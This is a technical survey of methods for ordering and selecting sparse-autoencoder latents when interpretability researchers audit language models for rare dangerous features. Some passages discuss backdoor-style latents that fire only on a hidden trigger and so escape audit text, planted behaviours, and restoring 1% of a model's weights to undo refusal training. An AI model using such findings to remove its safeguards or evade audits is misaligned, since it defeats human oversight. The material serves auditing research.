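In the first row, the output has levelled off, so the gradient misses a latent that matters. In the second, the latent is just above a threshold, and the gradient overstates its effect thirtyfold. In the third, each latent is a backup for the other, and neither method detects them unless someone removes both.

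Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from zero to the current values. It gives the correct answer of 1 in the first two rows and assigns 0.5 to each latent in the third. It needs several backward passes, but their number doesn't grow with the number of latents.

Real models show a similar pattern. Arora and colleagues ranked the components of four language models by several methods. The weaker gradient methods gave clearly different rankings from the better-performing methods for MLP blocks, which process each token separately, but not for attention heads, which move information between tokens. The stronger gradient methods gave rankings close to those from interchange interventions. An auditor could therefore use a good gradient method to draw up a shortlist and ablate only the latents on it, although both steps might still miss latents that can substitute for one another.

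### Equal use, unequal variance

To test whether variance reflects use, a researcher needs a network in which each feature's importance to behaviour is known. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two unrelated facts about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy fact was the value of one input, and the hard fact was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new data, and each fact had its own output, so the two features were equally important to behaviour.

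*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. Each feature divides the inputs in half, so the variance it explains is a quarter of the squared distance between its two average activations. A tenfold gap in variance therefore means that these averages are about three times as far apart for the easy feature as for the hard one. Ranking the features by mean squared activation would put the hard feature well below the easy one.

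When the researchers shifted activations along the small direction, they reversed every answer about the hard feature without changing any answer about the easy one, and a smaller shift was enough. When they kept only the top two principal components, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which needed at least four components. In networks trained on more easy features, the hard feature ranked lower among the components.

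Much of the gap came from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's variance kept growing long after its accuracy had reached the maximum. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Part of the remaining gap arose because a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads the signal over more directions.

Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the network output both with perfect accuracy. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a feature with a fixed strength and frequency $p$ has variance proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%. The rarer feature would therefore explain only 36% as much variance even if the network represented both equally strongly.

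These biases are common but not universal. In one type of image network, shape was the hardest feature to learn but explained the most variance. Combining a common training algorithm with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature by the end. Lampinen and colleagues also cite a study of a large image classifier in which simpler features tended to matter more to the network's decisions. Variance may therefore be a better guide in ordinary models than in an experiment designed to make all features equally useful.

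Lampinen and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could inherit the bias, since their training rewards reconstructing high-variance features. The argument follows directly from the loss, but they did not train any SAEs to check it, and the size of the problem in a language model's dictionary is still unknown.

### Orders trained on a task

If reconstruction gives the wrong order, an obvious remedy is to train each prefix on the task itself. Liao and Bega (2026) did this with images in *Goal-Oriented Ordered Autoencoding for Successive Refinement in Progressive Communication*. Their encoder turns a picture into an ordered list of codes, each chosen from 512 possibilities, and a receiver classifies the picture using the codes that have arrived so far. With 100 classes, random guessing is right 1% of the time.

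The first test used codes trained only to rebuild the picture. With 256 codes the rebuilt pictures looked good, but a classifier's accuracy fell from 77.5% on the original pictures to 18.9% on the rebuilt ones. This drop overstates how much information the codes had lost, because the classifier had been trained only on originals. One trained on rebuilt pictures might have scored higher.

The other comparisons used at most 36 codes, or 324 bits per image.

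| What the training rewarded | Ordered? | Accuracy with all 36 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Yes | 4.7% |
| Reconstruction and classification | Yes | 55.4% |
| Classification | No | 26.2% |
| Classification | Yes | 70.7% |
| Classification, with two refinements | Yes | 74.4% |

One refinement pulls images of the same class together in the code. The other tests six randomly chosen prefixes at each training step instead of all 36, which takes a sixth of the computation. With both, the first 25 codes gave 72.9%. These results show that an order trained on the task can put task information early. Ordering itself may not have caused the jump from 26.2% to 70.7%, since the ordered models went through two further stages of training.

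Liao and Bega also show what this training optimises. Let $y$ be the correct answer and $z_1, \dots, z_K$ the codes. The loss adds up, over all prefixes, the average of $-\log p(y \mid z_{\le i})$, where $z_{\le i}$ means the first $i$ codes. With the best possible decoder, that average equals the uncertainty that remains about the answer:

$$H(y \mid z_{\le i}) = H(y) - I(y;\, z_{\le i})$$

The information in a prefix is the sum of what each code adds to the codes before it, and code $i$ belongs to $K-i+1$ prefixes. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as maximising

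$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} (K-i+1)\; I(y;\, z_i \mid z_{<i})$$

Also subtracting a penalty proportional to $I(z;x)$, the total information the codes carry about the image $x$, gives a weighted form of the information bottleneck. This objective is higher when the codes, especially the early ones, carry information about the answer, and lower when they carry other information about the image.

The derivation assumes the best possible decoder and codes that depend on the answer only through the image. Liao and Bega also claim that each code adds no more than the one before it, which requires each code to contribute the same amount wherever it stands in the list. That assumption excludes codes that are informative only in combination. Suppose the answer is whether exactly one of two independent latents is active, and each is active half the time. Whichever latent comes first gives no information, and the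 second gives a full bit. An image encoder can avoid the problem by computing the answer and storing it in the first code. An auditor can't use that solution, because the latents are supposed to match the model's own features.

The method also worked less well with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The first few codes captured most of the useful information, so accuracy hardly changed with prefix length. Liao and Bega attribute this to transformers mixing information across the whole image early on, which leaves the codes largely redundant.

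*Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er, 2026) compares ordered training under different objectives. Its method applies the loss at every prefix length, as an ordered SAE does. For a linear autoencoder with orthonormal decoder directions, reconstruction gives the principal components in order of variance, as in nested dropout. With an objective that rewards separating labelled classes, the best solution is a different set of directions, ordered by the ratio of between-class to within-class variance.

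Suppose direction A has a variance of 9, all of it within classes, and direction B has a variance of 1, of which 0.9 is between classes. Ordering by reconstruction puts A first because it has more variance. Ordering by class separation puts B first because its ratio of between-class to within-class variance is $0.9/0.1 = 9$, while A's is zero. An auditor who reads only the first direction would therefore read A under one order and B under the other, though both orders come from the same data and the same nested training.

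The method recovered the principal components closely on both synthetic data and pictures of clothing. It recovered the class-separating directions well on synthetic data but less well on the pictures, which Talukder and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of optimising that objective. They also trained a small nonlinear network to recognise handwritten digits. The average size of each coordinate had a rank correlation of 0.956 with how well that coordinate alone could identify the digits. The correlation was 0.850 when a penalty on coordinate size imposed the order instead. Size can thus be a good guide to a coordinate's usefulness for a task when the network was trained for that task. However, these networks had a few dense coordinates rather than thousands of sparse latents.

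### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Several methods bring the output into the choice of latents for language models. The 197-latent core described earlier came from one of them. For each token $u$, Martin-Linares and Ling multiply latent $j$'s activation by the slope of the next-token loss along its direction. They then take the 99th percentile over the sampled tokens:

$$A_j = \text{99th percentile over } u \text{ of } \;\bigl|\,f_j(x_u)\; g_u^\top \bar d_j\,\bigr|$$

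where $\bar d_j$ is the direction scaled to length one. A high percentile picks out latents whose effect is repeatedly large without letting a single extreme token decide the score. But a latent that fires on fewer than 1% of the sampled tokens has a product of zero on more than 99% of them, so its score is exactly zero, however much it changes the output when it does fire. And since the candidates came only from the smallest prefix and the previous core, the reconstruction order had already excluded most of the dictionary before anyone measured an effect.

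The selected core improved some benchmark results, including absorption, but label scores fell sharply in dictionaries with few active latents. Martin-Linares and Ling acknowledge that the repeated training takes a lot of compute, and that ablation would measure importance more directly but require more compute.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and scored each SAE on how well its latents could be labelled and how well single latents steered the model. Steering means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation while the model writes. The two sets of scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the SAE that scored higher on labelling also scored higher on steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

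They then chose latents by how much amplifying each one changed the concentration of the next-token probabilities. This takes one extra model run per latent and improved steering scores by 52.52% on average over the best earlier selection method. Among the latents chosen this way, the link between good labels and good steering disappeared. An auditor who prefers latents with clear labels may therefore overlook some of the most influential ones.

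Matryoshka attribution, the method that Arora and colleagues propose, learns a complete order by effect. It gives every component a score, and at each training step it draws a random budget $k$. Component $i$ then keeps a share of its own value equal to

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1 and the constant $c_k$ makes the shares add up to the budget. The rest of the component's value comes from a different input. Gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer.

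For example, with scores of 2, 0 and −2 and a budget of 1, the three components keep 71%, 25% and 4% of their values. With a budget of 2, they keep 96%, 75% and 29%. The order is the same at both budgets, so one set of scores works for every budget. Older methods that learn a separate mask for each budget take about 50 times as much work as training on all budgets together.

On a public benchmark for finding the components behind a given behaviour, the method scored 5.6 on average, and the next best entry scored 1.95. The score measures how much of the behaviour survives as the model keeps more components, and it can exceed 1. It is a weak test of short lists, because half of its scale covers cases where the model keeps more than half of its components. On a second measure, which Arora and colleagues added to give more weight to small sets, the method either beat integrated gradients or came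 close behind, depending on the type of component (SAE latents in Llama-3.1-8B were one type). An auditor with little time would want the version whose training drew small budgets more often, which came out ahead on short lists but lost some of its lead on the main score.

The same method can rank a model's weights by their effect on a behaviour that matters for safety. The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which refuses harmful requests, with the version from before instruction training. They used prompts asking for harmful help and scored the answers with an automatic judge. Restoring 1% of the weights to their earlier values raised the harmful-compliance score from 2.6 to 84.0 and lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 81.0% to 79.5%. Restoring the top 1% ranked by a gradient method raised the harmful score to only 59.5 and did much more damage to the model's ability to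 follow instructions. Ranking by effect can thus find a small part of a model that controls a dangerous behaviour, provided someone can provoke the behaviour and score it.

A more general option is to train the whole dictionary to preserve the model's output. In an end-to-end SAE, the reconstruction replaces the original activation, the rest of the model runs on it, and training minimises the change in next-token probabilities. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the loss as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the replacement, with no term for reconstruction error. According to *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), such dictionaries need fewer active latents per token and fewer latents overall, because an ordinary SAE may use much of its capacity on features that have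 little effect on the output.

Each step of end-to-end training runs the later layers forwards and backwards, which takes a lot of compute for large models. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) studies a version that reduces this compute by training on reconstruction first and adding the output loss only for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens. End-to-end training changes which features get a latent but doesn't order the latents, so an auditor who wanted an order would have to combine it with a loss over prefixes.

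### A top-ranked latent that did not cause the failure

A latent can top a ranking and have an obvious interpretation, yet removing it can leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for latents linked to mistakes by GPT-2 small, an early language model. They used the same kind of name-completion task as Cunningham and colleagues, with objects such as "a drink" or "the keys". The model got 239 of 300 prompts right. The researchers then ranked the 24,576 latents of a layer-8 dictionary by how differently they fired on failures and successes.

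The top latent was on average 56 times as active on failures as on successes. Its automatic label was about cryptographic keys, and it fired almost exclusively on prompts where the object was "the keys". The model failed on 93.3% of those prompts but only 7.5% of the rest. The natural interpretation was that the model had confused house keys with encryption keys and lost track of the names.

Ablation did not support this explanation. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the latent from every token, accuracy on the 45 prompts about keys went from three correct answers (6.7%) to two (4.4%). The cause could lie in an earlier layer or in several latents acting together, as in the third row of the table of invented outputs. They removed only one latent at one layer, so the result rules out only the simplest explanation, that this latent alone was the cause.

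They also repeated the analysis with five random seeds. Prompts about keys had failure rates between 75% and 93.3% in every run, but this latent ranked first in only one. The seeds changed the prompts but not the dictionary, so the ranking varied between runs even though the latents were the same.

That instability matters less to an auditor who reads a few dozen latents, because every latent that came first under another seed was among the top five in the original run. The top three were nearly tied, with effect sizes of 2.93, 2.90 and 2.89. The failed ablation is a more serious warning, although it concerns a ranking by correlation with failure, not a trained order. A high rank by correlation gives an auditor a reason to run an intervention, but the cause remains unknown until the intervention succeeds.

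### Very frequent latents

Ordering features by firing rate has a different problem, which is that it puts dense latents first. Several studies have found these latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens and sometimes on more than half. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that researchers had not known whether they reflect real computation or are faults of SAE training, and argues that they reflect real computation. The types it identifies include latents that track a token's position in the text and latents tied to entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token.

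Dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens, are hard to label from examples. If a latent fires on half of all tokens, the passages that activate it have no subject in common, and a reader would have to think of measuring position or uncertainty to see the pattern. Some dense latents may well have large effects on the output, since a change in the model's certainty alters nearly every prediction. These would rank high by both behavioural effect and firing rate, but an auditor would still learn little from them about harmful goals. An audit could analyse them separately so that auditors don't spend their first hours on them.

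### Steering antibody models

The best direct evidence for reading from the top of the order comes from biology. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) studied models that generate antibodies one amino acid at a time, much as a language model generates text. Part of every antibody comes from one of six variants of a gene segment. The researchers looked for latents that would make a model produce more of a chosen variant.

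The first experiments used ordinary SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active. In the model's last layer, the best latent for one common variant predicted it with an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect and always predicting that variant would score about 0.51. But adding the directions of the three most predictive latents did not reliably increase the variant's share of the model's output. Two of the three fired on amino acids that all human versions of the segment have in common. Those two were useful markers in context, but there is no reason to expect them to control which variant the model writes.

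The researchers then trained ordered SAEs and searched only the first 50 latents. Latent 12 was positively linked to the variant and latent 49 negatively. They generated 1,000 antibodies at each steering strength. The correlation between strength and the variant's share was 0.943 for latent 12 and −0.980 for latent 49. Steering with early latents for another variant also worked in two further models, with correlations of 0.872 and 0.986. The largest of the three models had 764 million parameters, 45 times as many as the first.

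The result fits the idea that nesting keeps general features whole. An ordinary SAE may split the information about a variant across many latents, none of which controls the output alone. The ordered latents fired all along the antibody, while the ordinary ones fired at specific positions, so the latents that steered best were also harder to understand from examples.

The comparison leaves room for other explanations. The ordered SAEs had a quarter as many latents relative to the model's activations, and a smaller dictionary splits features less even without an order. For the first model, the ordered SAEs were also trained on 100,000 antibodies instead of 1.8 million and used a different sparsity rule. Haque and colleagues report steering with only four ordered latents and did not test any from late in the order, so the study can't show whether early latents steer better than late ones. They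 used rank to narrow the search to the first 50 latents but gene labels to choose which of those to try, and an auditor looking for an unknown danger has no such labels.

### The objective an auditor would need

To order a dictionary by behaviour, an auditor could apply the end-to-end loss to every prefix. Let $P(x)$ be the model's next-token probabilities on input $x$, and $P_k(x)$ the probabilities when the first $k$ latents supply the activation. The loss would be

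$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k} p_k\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(P(x) \,\Vert\, P_k(x)\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the weight on prefix $k$ and $\mathcal{D}$ is the training text. This would correct the bias towards high variance, since a small direction with a large effect on the output would now earn an early place. None of the studies above trains a language-model dictionary this way, so nobody yet knows how stable or readable the resulting order would be.

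Latents would still be ordered by average effect. Suppose one latent is active on 1% of tokens and changes the predictions by 0.01 nats each time, while another is active on one token in 10 million and changes them by 10 nats. Averaged over all tokens, the first contributes $10^{-4}$ nats and the second $10^{-6}$, so the common latent counts 100 times as much in the loss. Divergence also doesn't measure harm, because a switch between two harmless synonyms can change the probabilities as much as a switch from safe to unsafe code. Correcting for this requires weighting the error by harm, and someone would have to supply the weights.

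No choice of weights helps with a behaviour that $\mathcal{D}$ never elicits. A latent that fires only on a secret phrase absent from the training text receives no gradient from the loss, and swapping its position with that of any other latent that never fires on this text leaves the loss unchanged. Its rank therefore depends only on how training was initialized. If a latent also fires on ordinary text, that use can determine its rank. For instance, a latent for insecure code might rank fairly high because it fires on security tutorials, but this rank would give no information about the secret phrase.

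The definition of importance in end-to-end training has the same limit. *Identifying Functionally Important Features* calls a feature functionally important if it helps to explain the network's behaviour "on the training distribution". To train an order on a particular dangerous behaviour, an auditor needs inputs that provoke it and a way to score the response, as Arora and colleagues had for refusal. By then the auditor has already seen the behaviour, so the order can only help to locate its cause.

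## Experiments on rare features

An ordered audit can miss a feature that rarely activates but does great damage. Its latent may rank too low for anyone to read, the dictionary may never have learned it, or it may not activate on any of the text the auditor uses.

| What goes wrong | What the auditor has | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| The latent ranks low | A latent with examples, too far down the list | A different order, or a search of the labels |
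| The dictionary never learned the feature | No latent for it | A larger dictionary, or one trained on text where the feature is common |
| The feature never fires on the audit text | A latent with no examples and an arbitrary rank | Different text, or methods that look at the model's output |

An auditor who has an example of the concept can tell which problem applies by running the model on it. If a matching latent fires, the dictionary has learned the concept, and if none does, it probably hasn't. Without an example, the auditor can't tell whether a latent that doesn't fire represents a rare danger or nothing.

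### How rare a concept a dictionary can learn

"Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024), which extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, also measured which concepts its dictionaries had learned. It took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories, including chemical elements and cities, and looked for a feature specific to each concept in dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features.

In all three dictionaries, the chance of finding a latent specific to a concept passed 50% when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents (those that ever fire). The largest dictionary had about 12 million working latents, so it had even odds of including a concept that occurs slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, learning a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working latents. Reading them at three minutes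 each would take 50 million hours, so choosing which latents to read matters even more when a dictionary is large enough to include a rare danger.

The model could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. The missing boroughs may be represented by combinations of broader latents, much as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. A dangerous concept could likewise be spread over several latents with harmless labels.

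Later work supports the link between how often a concept appears in the training data and whether a dictionary learns it, but complicates the link with dictionary size. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an image dictionary that learned no latent for birds with purple underparts because the training pictures contained very few of them. The study also found that even untrained dictionaries match more concepts as they grow, because they offer more latents to choose from. Part of the apparent benefit of a larger dictionary can therefore be due to chance.

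Extra latents may also go to features that the dictionary already covers. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that take up a whole curved set of directions, so that a dictionary can keep reducing its error on one feature by adding latents. Suppose the $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and $n$ latents reduce the error on a feature in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. The best use of a fixed number of latents then gives feature $i$ a share

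$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, most new latents go to common features, and the number of features with at least one latent grows only as $N^{1/\gamma}$, where $N$ is the size of the dictionary. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a dictionary ten times as large covers 6.3 times as many features, and the rarest feature it covers is about 16 times as rare. A larger dictionary therefore still helps, but the auditor has to read more latents per feature.

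It is hard to say whether real dictionaries behave this way. Peter and Søgaard measured firing rates with a steep tail, but these are the rates of latents after any such splitting, so we can't infer the frequencies of the underlying features from them.

Training an SAE again from a different starting point may recover some missing features. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard SAEs trained on the same data shared as few as 30% of their features. An auditor could pool several dictionaries, but the resulting list would be longer and contain many duplicates.

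### Dictionaries for a narrow domain

An auditor can make the rare concept common in the dictionary's training text instead of enlarging the dictionary. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried this in *Decoding Dark Matter* with a general dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma-2b. They used a 9,200-token sample of physics papers to search a large collection of web pages for related passages, then continued training the dictionary on the 13.9 million tokens they selected.

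A keyword search gave good results on physics papers but much worse results on physics questions and answers. A search by meaning, which compares numerical summaries of passages, worked better on both. Reranking the passages by their estimated effect on training improved results slightly further. Training repeatedly on the original sample improved results on the papers but worsened them on the questions and answers, which suggests that the dictionary was learning the format of the papers.

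To measure coverage, the researchers listed the ten tokens that each latent's direction promotes most. They checked what share of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised dictionary covered a clearly larger share of rare tokens than one trained further on the whole web collection, and many of the additional tokens were physics terms. A token's presence on a latent's list is only indirect evidence that the latent represents the concept.

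In a second experiment, Muhamed and colleagues used five short biographies to find 8 million tokens of related text, then specialised a set of dictionaries for Pythia-70M on that text. At the same activation threshold, 908 latents were active in the specialised dictionaries and 602 in the general ones, an increase of 51%. Some of the additional latents may not represent rare concepts.

These latents helped correct a biased classifier. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to use gender to predict profession. The researchers removed the latents most responsible for this, using labelled data to decide how many to remove, and tested the classifier on all four combinations of gender and profession. Accuracy on the worst group was 88.5% with the specialised dictionaries and 76.0% with the general ones. After they retrained the classifier, worst-group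 accuracy was 89.5% and 89.0%, so most of the advantage disappeared.

Specialisation did not make the latents easier to label, and ordinary training on the narrower text still favours its most common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried tilted training, which replaces the average loss over $N$ examples with

$$\tilde L = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

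For losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the tilted loss is close to the average of 2 when $t$ is near zero, 3.7 when $t = 1$, and close to the maximum of 5 when $t$ is very large. A large tilt therefore makes the dictionary concentrate on the examples it reconstructs worst.

Tilting captured more rare tokens and produced latents with more accurate labels, but the latents became broader and gave less precise control over individual concepts. The average error also rose slightly in a small test model. The tilted loss doesn't distinguish rare dangers from rare misprints, so an auditor still has to choose the training text carefully.

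### A dictionary adapted to safety text

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, adapted a dictionary to safety. They took a dictionary of 131,072 latents from *Llama Scope* (2024), a public collection for Llama-3.1-8B, and trained it further on 654 million tokens. Half of the tokens came from 51 public sources of harmful requests, jailbreaks and safety dialogues, and the other half came from general text.

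After the adaptation, the share of variance explained on new safety text rose from 73% to 84%. On general text it stayed at 76%, perhaps because half the training text was general.

Li and colleagues count a latent as safety-related if it fires on a larger share of safety prompts than of general prompts. Their score for latent $j$ is

$$\text{Score}(j) = \log\frac{p_j^{\text{safe}}}{1-p_j^{\text{safe}}} - \log\frac{p_j^{\text{gen}}}{1-p_j^{\text{gen}}}$$

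apart from a small constant that avoids division by zero. Here $p_j^{\text{safe}}$ and $p_j^{\text{gen}}$ are the shares of prompts in each set that activate the latent. On one set of safety prompts, the number of latents with a positive score rose from 54,390 to 58,729, a gain of 4,339 or 8%. On a set of harmless prompts that merely look dangerous, it rose from 30,861 to 34,367, a gain of 3,506 or 11%. Latents that newly met the criterion included ones for money laundering, stalking and common jailbreak phrases.

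These counts exaggerate how many dangerous concepts the dictionary contains. The original 54,390 latents make up 41% of the dictionary, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that these include latents for health statistics and academic roles. Many latents also changed direction during the extra training, so a latent's index in the adapted dictionary may no longer refer to the same concept.

The new latents were only partly useful. Li and colleagues used the safety latents to select and generate 2,400 examples for training a model to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. They then compared the examples from the two dictionaries.

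| Model trained on the examples | Measure | Original dictionary | Adapted dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Overall score | 87.1 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Unsafe answers to one set of jailbreaks | 26.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | Overall score | 82.3 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | Unsafe answers to the same jailbreaks | 12.5% | 10.7% |

On another jailbreak test, the share of unsafe answers rose for both models. Li and colleagues conclude that the public dictionary is good enough for their purpose, and that adapting it mainly adds robustness to jailbreaks. The experiment doesn't show whether the new latents would help auditors find dangers they weren't already looking for.

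The score may be more useful to auditors than the extra latents because it can rank a dictionary's latents without penalising rare ones. A latent that fires on 1% of safety prompts and 0.01% of general ones scores 4.6, while one that fires on 60% and 40% scores 0.8. Based on the latents' labels, the researchers classed 40 of the 50 highest-scoring latents as safety-related and none of the 50 lowest. But the ranking depends on having prompts that activate the dangerous feature.

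### Latents that stay silent on the audit text

The number of latents that never fire depends on the choice of text as well as on rarity. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9b. On average, 15% of the latents in a layer never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times.

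Simple changes to the text made many of these latents activate. When the researchers used passages of 1,024 tokens instead of 256, only 5% of latents never activated. When they kept the short passages but used text closer to the dictionaries' training data, only 1% never did. An auditor should therefore try better-matched text before collecting more of the same kind. But 1% is still about 1,300 latents per dictionary, and the auditor would have no examples to read for them.

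Features that respond only to a hidden trigger are a harder case, because ordinary data do not activate them. For these and other inactive features, an auditor can try to work from the model's output instead.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to test

A test with a thousand queries can miss a failure that appears when the model handles a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this risk from the test queries that came closest to failing. It measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer shows the behaviour. This probability can be small but positive even if every answer in the test was safe.

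Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large $n$, it often follows

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. They fit these to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend the curve to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. The negative logarithm of the probability falls from 9.2 to 6.9, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies it by three quarters. Two more tenfold increases give 5.2 and 3.9, or probabilities of 0.6% and 2%. The forecast is therefore that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce the behaviour about 2% of the time.

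The researchers tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over all test sizes. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries did so in 72%. The forecasts also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and self-preservation, where the researchers varied the instructions given to the model.

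Total risk can be high even if each query is unlikely to cause harm. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

An auditor who already knows which behaviour to score can use a forecast to supply the frequency $q_i$ in the formula for expected harm, but the forecast doesn't identify the feature responsible. The method also assumes that real queries resemble the test queries, so it can't predict failures that occur only on kinds of input missing from the test. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and a service with billions of queries would need to extrapolate further.

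### Amplifying the difference between two versions

If a model picked up a rare behaviour during recent training, an auditor can look for it by exaggerating what that training changed. The interpretability company Goodfire describes the method in a 2025 research note, *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. Let $z$ be the model's logits, the scores it converts into next-token probabilities. At each step, the auditor samples from

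$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

With two possible tokens, amplification multiplies the new odds by $(\text{new odds}/\text{old odds})^{\alpha}$. If training raised the odds of a harmful token from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000, amplification with $\alpha = 1$ raises them to 1 in 200. If training didn't change the odds, amplification doesn't either, so it can't bring out a behaviour that was equally likely before and after training.

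Goodfire tested it on three small or medium-sized models:

| Model | Harmful answers, ordinary sampling | Harmful answers, amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice that was 5% bad | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a training run | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A model with a planted behaviour, on ordinary prompts | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

In the OLMo test, the model gave harmful answers 1 time in 100 after the full training run, so amplification gave an early warning. But the prompt asked for something harmful, and many of the answers were only rude remarks about a birthday party. The planted behaviour already appeared occasionally without amplification, so the method had a difference to magnify. Goodfire also cautions that amplified rates overstate how common a behaviour is, so auditors can't use them to estimate frequency.

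The same idea can work on a model's weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates planted behaviours by keeping only the main direction in which fine-tuning changed each weight matrix.

An auditor who compares two models' features instead of their outputs still has to choose which features to examine. Anthropic warns that one comparison can turn up thousands of features unique to one model. An SAE may not be necessary, since *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) finds that a method based on a language model performs about as well as an SAE-based one and usually identifies more abstract differences.

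### Labelling every latent

If automatic labels were cheap and accurate, an auditor could label every latent in the dictionary and search the labels for dangerous features, and a latent's rank would hardly matter. Paulo and colleagues tested how close this is to practical by having Llama 3.1 70B label each latent from 40 passages that activate it.

They compared several ways to check a label. In detection, a language model uses the label to judge whether a whole passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that do. In simulation, the older method, it predicts the strength of activation at every token. These are the estimated costs with Llama 70B at 2024 prices:

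| Step | Cost per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|
| Writing the labels | \$20 |
| Detection, 100 passages per latent | \$588 |
| Fuzzing, 100 passages per latent | \$676 |
| Simulation, cheapest version | \$3,600 |

At these prices, labelling a dictionary of 65,000 latents costs \$13, and checking the labels by both detection and fuzzing costs about \$820. Reading the same dictionary by hand would take 3,250 hours. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports higher costs of about \$50 for 540 latents, or 9 cents each, including 8 cents for checking. Even at that price, the whole dictionary would cost about \$6,000, so cost is no longer a good reason to leave latents unlabelled.

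Accuracy is a bigger obstacle. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels, and the ratings had rank correlations of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Fuzzing and detection are thus informative but far from a substitute for human judgement. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), they take about a seventeenth as long as simulation, and their scores have a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores. In *Llama Scope*, about 10% of the sampled latents had no understandable pattern.

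Ordinary labels describe what activates a latent, but some latents are easier to describe by what they make the model write. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation but activates on text with no simple pattern. On average, latents with poor ordinary labels had slightly better descriptions based on their effects. A search of ordinary labels could miss such a latent even if its effect were dangerous.

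Labels also fit strong activations better than weak ones, especially if the labelling model sees only the strongest examples. Showing it a wider range of examples helps, but can produce labels that are too broad.

Paulo and colleagues did not break label accuracy down by firing rate, so the evidence on rare latents is indirect. In Peter and Søgaard's Matryoshka SAE, labels were less accurate for the outermost latents, which usually fire least in such dictionaries. *FADE* (2025) finds that labels fit worse in larger SAEs, and suggests that larger SAEs divide concepts so finely that a slightly wrong label doesn't match the latent at all. Paulo and colleagues, who used different scoring methods, found higher scores in larger SAEs.

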